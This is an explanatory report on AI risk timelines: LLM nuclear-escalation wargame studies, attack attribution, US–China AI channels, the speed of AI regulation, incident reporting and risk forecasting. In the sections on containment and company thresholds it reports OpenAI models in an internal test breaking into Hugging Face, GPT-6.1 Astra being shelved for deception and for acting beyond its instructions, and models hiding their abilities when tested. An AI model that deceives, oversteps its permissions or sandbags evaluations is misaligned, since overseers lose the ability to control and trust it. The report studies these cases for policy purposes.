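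Two studies from August 2026 asked models for single decisions instead of having them play whole games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 expert-written scenarios. In the crisis scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, nearly always as a threat. When a model was asked the same crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24%, it recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. A leader with ten minutes to decide may ask only once and not see that the model's answer could vary.

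*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a scenario where a nuclear launch guarantees victory and the opponent can't retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs but never in Japanese. Other models launched nearly every time in every language.

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, with very different results:

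| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Launch wins at once, no retaliation possible | 93–100% of answers |
| Payne | Long crisis with a deadline | every game |
| Payne | Long crisis without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One choice among five responses to a crisis | under 2% of answers |

A rate per game will be higher than a rate per answer because each game gives a model many chances to escalate, but the design of the game matters as much as the model. No single figure from these studies can serve as the probability that an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear attack.

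### Models compared with human players

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 national security experts play out a US–China crisis near Taiwan in 48 teams. Three OpenAI models then simulated teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9. Human teams that started with a de-escalatory move turned aggressive in the second round 65% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-4o.

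The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed with each other. Describing all of them as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what they chose. A leader who replaced a meeting with such a model would save time but lose the objections that make a meeting useful.

Those models are now old, and none of the 2026 experiments described above included human players. Simulated games can reveal unstable advice or a dangerous reaction to deadlines before a government buys a system, but not what the government would then do. Real leaders fear for their own lives, answer to allies and voters, and can stall or ask for more information. The models in these games also acted alone, whereas in a real crisis a model would more likely advise people, who may ignore it or trust it too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares cadets at the US Military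 Academy with the general public, suggests that training can reduce excessive trust.

### When nobody knows who attacked

A missile's path shows roughly where it came from, but the source of a cyberattack or an outbreak may not be clear for months. The FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures 25 days after the attack became public. The United States and Britain took almost eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya, the destructive software that spread around the world in June 2017. Early news reports suggested Iraq was behind the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists in 2001, but nearly seven years later the FBI blamed a scientist at a US Army laboratory.

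The response window then depends on how long leaders can resist pressure to retaliate. If they feel they must respond within three days and attribution takes 25 days, as it did with Sony, the window is 3 − 25 = −22 days, and they would have to act on a guess or accept looking weak.

AI could slow attribution. Investigators used to suspect a state when an attack was too large or skilled for ordinary criminals, but one person with AI agents can now attack hundreds of organisations. Anthropic took about ten days to map the Chinese-linked campaign of 2025, and it had its own records of what the attackers had asked Claude to do. No company would have such records if the attackers had run an open-weight model themselves. The intruder may also not be acting for anyone. Hugging Face found that its attacker was an OpenAI model in a test.

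False information adds to the delay. Akita reports that unverified videos circulated widely during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, and that AI seems to have altered some of them. Governments may first have to establish whether an outbreak was an attack. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19.

The most dangerous case would be a cyberattack on a country's missile-warning network during a crisis. Its leaders might have minutes to decide whether the intruder was a spy, a criminal or an enemy preparing a nuclear strike. In most other cases, the pressure to respond quickly is political, because a state that can still retaliate next month can wait for better evidence. Meanwhile, it can disconnect systems or treat patients without knowing who attacked.

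### Channels between Washington and Beijing

Direct communication could help governments avoid such mistakes. On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a US–China dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. China confirmed both measures the next day in nearly the same words (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

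Earlier hotlines took different amounts of time to set up, and having one did not guarantee an answer:

| Channel | Agreed | Working | In a later crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow | June 1963 | August 1963 | Leaders exchanged messages during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war |
| US–China defence ministries | February 2008 | April 2008 | China declined a call after the US shot down its balloon in February 2023 |
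| US–China AI incidents | September 2026 | Still in development on 12 November | – |

Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their direct line eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, during which Washington had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long Soviet message. The line started working 71 days after they signed the agreement. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* described the AI channel as still in development in mid-November, 48 days after its announcement, so it was not unusually late by comparison.

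The refused call in 2023 shows a more serious problem, because a line is useless if one side won't answer. In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency. Chupilkin's result with messages supports this only weakly, because it comes from models in a very simple game. Even a good line would be of limited use to a president with ten minutes to decide. It would help more after a cyberattack of unknown origin, when the two governments might have days to compare evidence. But the planned channel is for serious incidents involving each country's own AI models, so it may not cover an attack that neither country admits to.

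The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while according to China's account, AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

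It would go further than the countries' earlier agreement, described in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, that AI should never decide to use nuclear weapons. But without a text, nobody can tell which decisions it covers or what counts as involvement. It would also be hard to enforce. FAS warns that countries may be unable to verify human control of each other's nuclear weapons, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says no method exists to verify whether an advanced model will make catastrophically escalatory decisions.

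## How long laws and safety rules take to act

Laws and safety rules can delay attackers' access to a dangerous model or make defenders prepare for it sooner. But making the rules takes time, mostly in the "deciding" step of the response window. Some recent AI rules took effect within days, while the European Union's took years.

### The steps of a public response

A government usually has to notice a danger, establish the facts, agree on a response, draft the rules, pass them, set up an agency and enforce them. The EU AI Act went through all these steps. The table follows it up to the point when the European Commission could fine the makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT:

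| Steps | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem, establish the facts | Expert group, June 2018 | White paper, February 2020 | 20 |
| Agree on an approach, draft it | February 2020 | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | 14 |
| Agree on the text with parliament and governments | April 2021 | Political deal, December 2023 | 32 |
| Pass it | December 2023 | In force, August 2024 | 8 |
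| Build up the agency, start enforcing | August 2024 | Power to fine, August 2026 | 24 |

The total is 98 months, or just over eight years. The Commission's draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so negotiators had to add them after ChatGPT came out 19 months later. The first duties for these models began 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and fines became possible after 44 months.

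Different parts of the law apply from different dates:

| What applies | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on a few uses | 2 February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties for makers of new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| The same duties for models already on the market | 2 August 2027 | 75 |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 (proposed delay: up to 2 December 2027) | 63 (79) |
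| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 (proposed delay: up to 2 August 2028) | 75 (87) |

The Commission proposed the delays in November 2025, largely because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Guidance for general-purpose models was also late. Özcan and colleagues note that the voluntary code of practice, which helps developers comply, was finalized in July 2025, only weeks before the duties began.

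American states have been faster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first frontier-AI bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, was introduced in January 2025 and took effect in January 2026, 12 months later and 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 and passed it in June, but the governor did not sign it until December. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, 22 months after its introduction.

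Illinois has since passed a law too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. This may be one reason they took less time than the EU's, since a state can require a company to publish a safety plan without first setting up an agency that can judge it.

### A rule that took effect in three days

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, can act much faster than a legislature. On 16 November 2026 it filed a rule on the use of advanced AI chips through data centres abroad, and the rule took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other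 countries. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence, until mid-February 2027.

BIS acted quickly because it already had the legal power and the staff, and because it used an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, two months after companies had to start complying.

The three days leave out most of the history. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the gap that the rule narrows to January 2009, when BIS advised that renting out computing power was not an export. Even counting only from October 2022, when the United States began restricting advanced chips for China, the rule took 49 months. If it works, it will slow the Chinese companies that publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and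 so lengthen the open-weight lag. It can't affect models that people have already downloaded.

Rules issued quickly are also easy to undo. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and some model weights, in January 2025 and gave companies 120 days to comply. In May, the month of the deadline, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It remained in the regulations for another 18 months, until the November 2026 rule removed most of it. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) describes a rule of 29 September 2025 that BIS suspended after 42 days, following trade talks with China.

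A rule can still need clarifying years after it takes effect. In May 2026, BIS had to publish guidance confirming that a chip restriction from November 2023 still applied to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026).

### The bills before Congress

By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven that cleared committee over the summer had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September.

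*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious proposals as of 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
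| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government staff inside the companies | Government safety standards, before internal as well as public use |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain abilities. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the law took effect. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the proposal's biggest problem.

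If the law took effect on 1 January 2027, most of its measures would apply from July 2028. If open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, anyone could by then download the equivalent of a closed model released between December 2027 and March 2028. Officials could use the emergency power before then, but only if they noticed the danger without the testing system that the rest of the law would create.

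### Comparing lawmaking with AI progress

The next table converts these intervals into growth in AI's cyber time horizon, using AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months. It also shows how many open-weight lags fit into each interval.

| Interval | Months | Growth in time horizon | Open-weight lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-access rule, filing to effect | 0.1 | almost none | almost none |
| California's SB 53, introduction to effect | 12 | 6-fold | 2–3 |
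| SAFE AI Act, passage to most measures | 18 | 14-fold | 3–5 |
| New York's RAISE Act, introduction to effect | 22 | 26-fold | 3–6 |
| EU, ChatGPT's release to first duties for such models | 32 | 110-fold | 5–8 |

The growth figures show what would happen if the recent trend continued for the whole period. Direct tests also show rapid improvement. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites a finding by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that, in the 18 months to early 2026, the best public models went from making almost no progress in an attack on a simulated company network to completing more than half of the attack. They completed nearly six times as many steps as their predecessors, and a full attempt cost about £65.

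A legislature can't write a new law for each model at this pace, but it doesn't need to if an existing law covers future models. With the drafting and negotiating already done, the delay for the next dangerous model is the time the regulator takes to test it or order a halt. Companies may also prepare before a law takes effect, so the intervals in the table somewhat overstate the delay.

### Reports within hours or days

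Incident-reporting rules shorten the noticing step by making developers tell the authorities when something goes wrong:

| Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

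These reporting deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident or establishes that it happened, so an intrusion can go undetected for months before they start. A report may also come too late for the first victims, though it could still help to stop the next campaign. In the AI-driven PaperCut campaign, the last known server break-in came about 49 hours after the attacker began, so a developer with 72 hours to report could have reported on time but after the campaign was over.

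The deadlines are least useful for open-weight models, because a developer usually can't see what people do with a model on their own machines.

### Testing and blocking before release

Testing before release gives officials a chance to act while a model is still under its developer's control. Some tests are fast enough. The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot launched it and four days before the date Moonshot had promised to release its weights. But neither government had authority over a Chinese company's release, so even a much worse result could only have served as a warning. Biology tests with laboratory work take far longer, as the novice trial showed.

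Blocking a closed model can take only days. The US order of June 2026 made Anthropic switch off two models almost at once. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and automatically halts a training job if its monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. People need additional time to notice a problem and decide to give the order.

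Rules about release also don't cover how companies use models before then. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in an internal test, so a check before public release would not have prevented the attack. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that regulators pay too little attention to how companies contain and use their models. Hashim and colleagues describe only one of the three bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, as requiring tests before internal use.

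### Company thresholds

Some AI companies have set their own thresholds for model ability. When a model reaches one, the company has to add safeguards before it continues development or releases the model. The highest threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model reaches this level if, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

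On 7 August 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out Critical abilities in its next model, Astra, and was pausing some of the work. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model was the first to meet the framework's Critical threshold and would need stronger safeguards. OpenAI took 25 days from its public warning to its decision, and it released the model as GPT-6 Astra later in September. A company can act this quickly because it has the test results, makes the rules and runs the servers.

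That concentration of control is also the system's main weakness, because the company can loosen its rules as well as tighten them when a model approaches the limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began revising the framework just as Astra approached its top threshold. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to revise it, since the Hugging Face incident had exposed weaknesses in how the company contained its models during research. New monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

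In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies argued that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". They asked Congress for binding standards and compulsory independent audits. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from METR and three other organisations would examine OpenAI's models and monitoring from inside the company. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

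### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns its researchers raised during testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

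OpenAI made this pause in time because it found the fault and decided to act before anyone outside the company had access to the model. It still controlled every copy, and no customer depended on the model. The case also shows that a commercial developer will sometimes give up a planned release for safety reasons.

However, OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence about models already in use. GPT-6 Astra, the model that 6.1 was meant to improve on, had come out earlier that month. Two related models, Sol and Luna, had followed the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The decision left all three on the market. It doesn't show that they were free of the same faults, or that OpenAI would withdraw a product with paying customers.

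The faults were also in the model's own behaviour, so the case doesn't show how OpenAI would treat an obedient model that was very useful to criminals. A shelved model can still cause harm inside the company, as the Hugging Face incident showed. The pause also didn't stop progress for long. AISI was reporting on GPT-6.2 Astra in December.

### Acting early or acting late

The case for waiting is that early rules rest on poor evidence. Lawmakers may target the wrong danger, and a rule that restricts attackers may also restrict defenders and researchers. The June order against Anthropic did this when it cut off businesses and governments in allied countries. Small security firms and universities could also struggle more than large companies to pay for compulsory tests, and outdated rules may be hard to repeal.

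Özcan and colleagues argue against waiting for clear evidence of danger before acting on open-weight models, because that evidence may arrive only after a dangerous model is public. They also argue that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence that these models are safe. Delay is much more harmful with open-weight models than with closed ones, because a government that acts six months late on a closed model can still order changes, while one that acts even a day after weights are published can only try to limit the harm.

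This difference suggests acting earliest on irreversible steps and accepting more delay elsewhere. It also favours measures that would be useful even if the danger proves small, such as incident reports and faster repairs. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends agreeing on basic safeguards now and strengthening them as AI becomes more capable. As a developer, OpenAI has an interest in which safeguards count as basic, but the approach would at least let lawmakers correct early mistakes.

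### Rules that wait for a threshold

Lawmakers could also pass a rule in advance that takes effect only when a model reaches a measured level of ability. They would do the slow work of drafting, hiring and designing tests beforehand, and developers of weaker models would bear little of the burden. A shared threshold could ease competitive pressure too. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes OpenAI's argument that a laboratory can lose ground if it holds back alone, but common rules would also bind its rivals.

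The trigger has to come early enough for the safeguards to be ready. If models become dangerous at a time horizon of D, the safeguards need L months to take effect and the doubling time is d, the trigger should be no higher than

T = D × 2^(−L/d)

Suppose the dangerous level is an invented 40 hours and the doubling time is 4.7 months:

1. Safeguards that take 3 months need a trigger of about 26 hours.
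2. Safeguards that take 18 months need a trigger of about 2.8 hours.
3. If the doubling time is really 2.9 months, the 18-month safeguards need a trigger of about half an hour.

A trigger of half an hour would cover many models that are far from dangerous, so the objection to acting early would apply again. Shortening the preparation allows a more precise trigger.

Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, so there is more time to act if the aim is only to prepare for downloadable models. If defensive measures start when a closed model reaches 40 hours, those that take 3 months would be in place 1 to 4 months before a comparable open-weight model appeared, while those that take 18 months would be 11 to 14 months late.

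The scheme depends on measuring ability reliably. AISI's estimate for frontier models was about 2 hours or about 14 hours, depending on how many tokens they could use, so the token limit used in testing would have determined whether an 8-hour threshold applied. Models that recognise a test may also hide what they can do, and developers have a reason to choose tests that produce low scores. OpenAI's proposal leaves the exact threshold open.

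Computing power is easier to measure. The new chip rule applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. BIS counts linked data centres together, so a company can't avoid the limit by spreading its chips across them. But computing power doesn't directly measure what a model can do. As training requires less of it, a fixed limit would miss more and more capable models.

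Another weakness is that rules differ between countries and companies. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

Finally, a government may not enforce its own rule when the time comes. By then the rule affects products and trade, so the companies and foreign governments that stand to lose have a strong reason to lobby against it. Making the safeguards start automatically might help, because officials who wanted a delay would have to act in public. But the EU had also fixed its dates in law, and the Commission still proposed moving them.

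## How the timelines are forecast and how forecasts have fared

A rule that takes effect at a threshold protects people only if the people who wrote it correctly judged how soon models will reach the dangerous level. That judgement is a capability forecast, meaning a forecast of what a model can do in a test. A forecast of harm, such as the chance of an epidemic in 2028, also depends on whether anyone attacks, whether the attack works and how well the defence responds. Researchers can check a capability forecast as soon as a new model comes out, but may have to wait decades to check a forecast of rare harm.

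### Four ways to make a forecast

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend | Past measurements, such as AISI's time horizons | A date for reaching a given level |
| Asking people | Estimates from experts and skilled forecasters | A median estimate and a range |
| Multiplying along an attack | Attempts, chance of success at each step, damage per success | Expected attacks or losses per year |
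| Using a base rate | What past attackers did, how often and how fast | A starting estimate for future attackers |

Extending a trend takes little work and is hard to improve on. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that now have answers. Individual participants did no better than a simple rule that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that even the median beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen, which favored simple rules.

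When there is no trend to extend, forecasters usually ask people for estimates. In a Delphi study, experts first give estimates alone, then discuss and revise them. This takes a lot of work. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 security experts and recruited nine, each of whom had to make about 50 estimates with ranges and reasons.

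Forecasters often combine methods. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases, base rates and expert judgement to estimate the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. The estimate rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI helps with planning and adds ten percentage points to the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza. The report estimates that this increase would cause 12,000 more expected deaths a year. That implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.0085), so the yearly figure is an average over many years without an attack and a few with very many deaths.

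### Why dependence between steps matters

Suppose an attack has four steps, ten groups attempt it each year, and the average group has a 50% chance of succeeding at each step. These numbers are invented.

1. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all four is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.
2. Ten attempts a year then produce 0.625 successful attacks, or one every 19 months on average.
3. Now suppose half the groups are skilled and have a 90% chance at each step, while the other half have a 10% chance. The average for each step is still 50%.
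4. The chance that a randomly chosen group completes the attack is 0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴, or about 33%.
5. Ten attempts now produce 3.3 successful attacks a year, or one every 3.7 months.

The result is five times higher because a group that completes the first step is probably skilled, so its chance at the second step is 82% rather than 50%. Multiplication still works if the modeller uses these conditional chances (0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.90 ≈ 0.33), but not if each step's average comes from a separate study. Dependence between steps can also lower the result, for example when an early step alerts the defenders.

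*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, finds that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, usually without justifying it. It gives the example of an AI model that is good at writing malware, which is probably also good at avoiding detection. The two skills don't always improve together, though, since Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at exploiting flaws but hardly better at avoiding detection.

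Estimating the links between inputs takes a lot of work, because ten inputs have 45 possible pairs. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which are diagrams showing how factors depend on each other. But a factor that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, separate probabilities, and there is rarely enough data to estimate them.

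### The study of AI and epidemics

In early 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, finished surveying 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's answers:

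| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, leading models had to stay closed and resist attempts to bypass their protections, and the law had to require DNA suppliers to check customers and orders. Those conditions aren't met in late 2026, because developers publish strong open-weight models, and 36 of 38 suppliers filled the test order that they should have stopped.

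Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched them in April 2025, within months of the survey. By the following winter, NTI was reporting that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all outperformed human experts on the test.

This early arrival doesn't automatically raise the risk to 1.5%, because participants may have imagined a model that could also do many other things they expected in the 2030s. A later survey supports this reading. Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* some months after the o3 result, and the median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose, because the later survey had different respondents and its definition also covered outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage.

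The same 77 people predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks in Active Site's laboratory trial:

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters underestimated AI's test scores in one survey and overestimated its practical help in the next. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were the least accurate, but there were only 17 of them, so this could be chance.

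After seeing the result, 65 people answered again, and their median estimate of the risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents had disagreed widely in the first round, when a quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at least 200 times higher, at 1% or more.

Respondents also predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They would raise their estimate of the risk of an outbreak to 0.7% if a repeat found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. Rodriguez and colleagues expect newer models to help more, so a repeat would test how much those models help and how accurate the forecasts were.

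### Models of AI-enabled cyber risk

Murray and colleagues modelled nine types of cyberattack, from simple phishing to espionage by leading states. For each they calculated

yearly losses = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first estimated these factors for a world without useful AI, drawing on incident reports, case studies and an expert's review. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score on one of two hacking benchmarks. With the best models of late 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing.

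The estimated effects of AI are much weaker evidence than the scores. Human experts judged only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five invented experts. Where both gave estimates, the increase in total risk estimated by the humans was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their models also leave out any new defences, so the models can't be used to estimate a response window.

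*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar calculation to look for a common safety threshold for AI companies. It starts from global cybercrime losses of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Under its central assumptions, keeping the added harm from a model like Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year would require restricting access enough to cut the risk to about 1.5% of what public access would create. That implies public access would add about $67 billion of harm a year, but the result depends on values that Anterola and colleagues chose themselves.

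The inputs to these models vary greatly in quality:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| AI test scores | Measured |
| Losses reported to the FBI | Counted, but many victims don't report |
| Global losses | Estimated from surveys and security spending |
| Attackers and attempts | Judged from incident reports, which miss many failures |
| Success at each step | Judged, with some incident data |
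| AI's effect on any of these | Judged |
| How much restricted access reduces harm | Assumed |

For biology, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a numerical threshold at all.

### Past attackers' planning times

Zhang's taxonomy of attackers uses a base rate for planning time rather than risk. The underlying data cover 1,360 American terrorism cases from 1980 to 2016, but only 272 had usable dates. According to Zhang, about 5% of those 272 plots took less than a day to plan, half took 95 days or less, and 98% took no more than three years.

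If future attackers behaved the same way, half of those who started planning on the day a model became downloadable would be ready within about three months. Applying these measured dates to AI misuse is a judgement. Most terrorist plots are far simpler than a biological attack, and the four-fifths of cases without usable dates may have followed a different pattern. Zhang also included categories for plans of less than a day and of one to seven days, partly because AI may shorten planning. The data end in 2016, so they can't show whether it does.

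### How dated claims have fared

Forecasters have mostly expected AI capability to improve more slowly than it has. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, to the progress that AI then made on four benchmarks. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. But the same forecasters overestimated how fast green hydrogen and carbon capture would advance.

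AISI had to cut its doubling-time estimate from 8 months to 4.7 after only three months, and OpenAI matched the early Mythos Preview far sooner than Anthropic had expected.

Claims about what AI can't do have gone out of date just as fast. In February 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) reported a "distinct capability ceiling" because models consistently failed hacking challenges that needed long planning. Two months later, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network. The tests differed, and the paper didn't predict that the ceiling would last, but a defender who relied on it would have had little time to adjust.

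The best-known dated warning about biology did better. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI might help many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks within two to three years. In June 2026, almost three years later, Anthropic said its model Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift. By Anthropic's assessment the capability arrived roughly on time, but the company was in effect judging its own chief executive's forecast, and two years after the warning the novice trial had found no clear benefit. No biological attack with mass casualties has been publicly linked to AI, but that doesn't refute Amodei, who warned about what AI would make possible and did not give a date for an attack.

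Forecasts of harm are harder to score. The State of AI Report, a yearly review that grades its own predictions, forecast in 2025 that within a year a cyberattack using deepfakes or AI agents would cause the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN. It later marked this "Partial", noting that AI risks had reached the UN. The prediction combined an attack, its method and a political reaction, so a single grade shows little about how well the forecasters understood the danger.

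Whether a forecast comes true can also depend on how the question was worded. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* does not count the order as such a restriction, because the models were already on sale.

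In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. They gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031, which implies an overall chance of about 16% by 2031.

Experts also forecast that victims would report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Reported losses had doubled in three years, from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. At that rate, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. Experts therefore expected growth to slow even with rapid AI progress, which is a risky forecast given how well extrapolating simple trends worked in the 2022 tournament.

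### Why the errors persist

The most basic problem in checking these forecasts is that catastrophes are rare. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. The chance of five years without an epidemic is 98.5% on the first estimate and 92.7% on the second, so five quiet years do little to show which expert is right. It would take about 57 quiet years for the evidence to favour the lower estimate by two to one. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, as Jackson and colleagues point out, but modellers of AI catastrophes have no such records.

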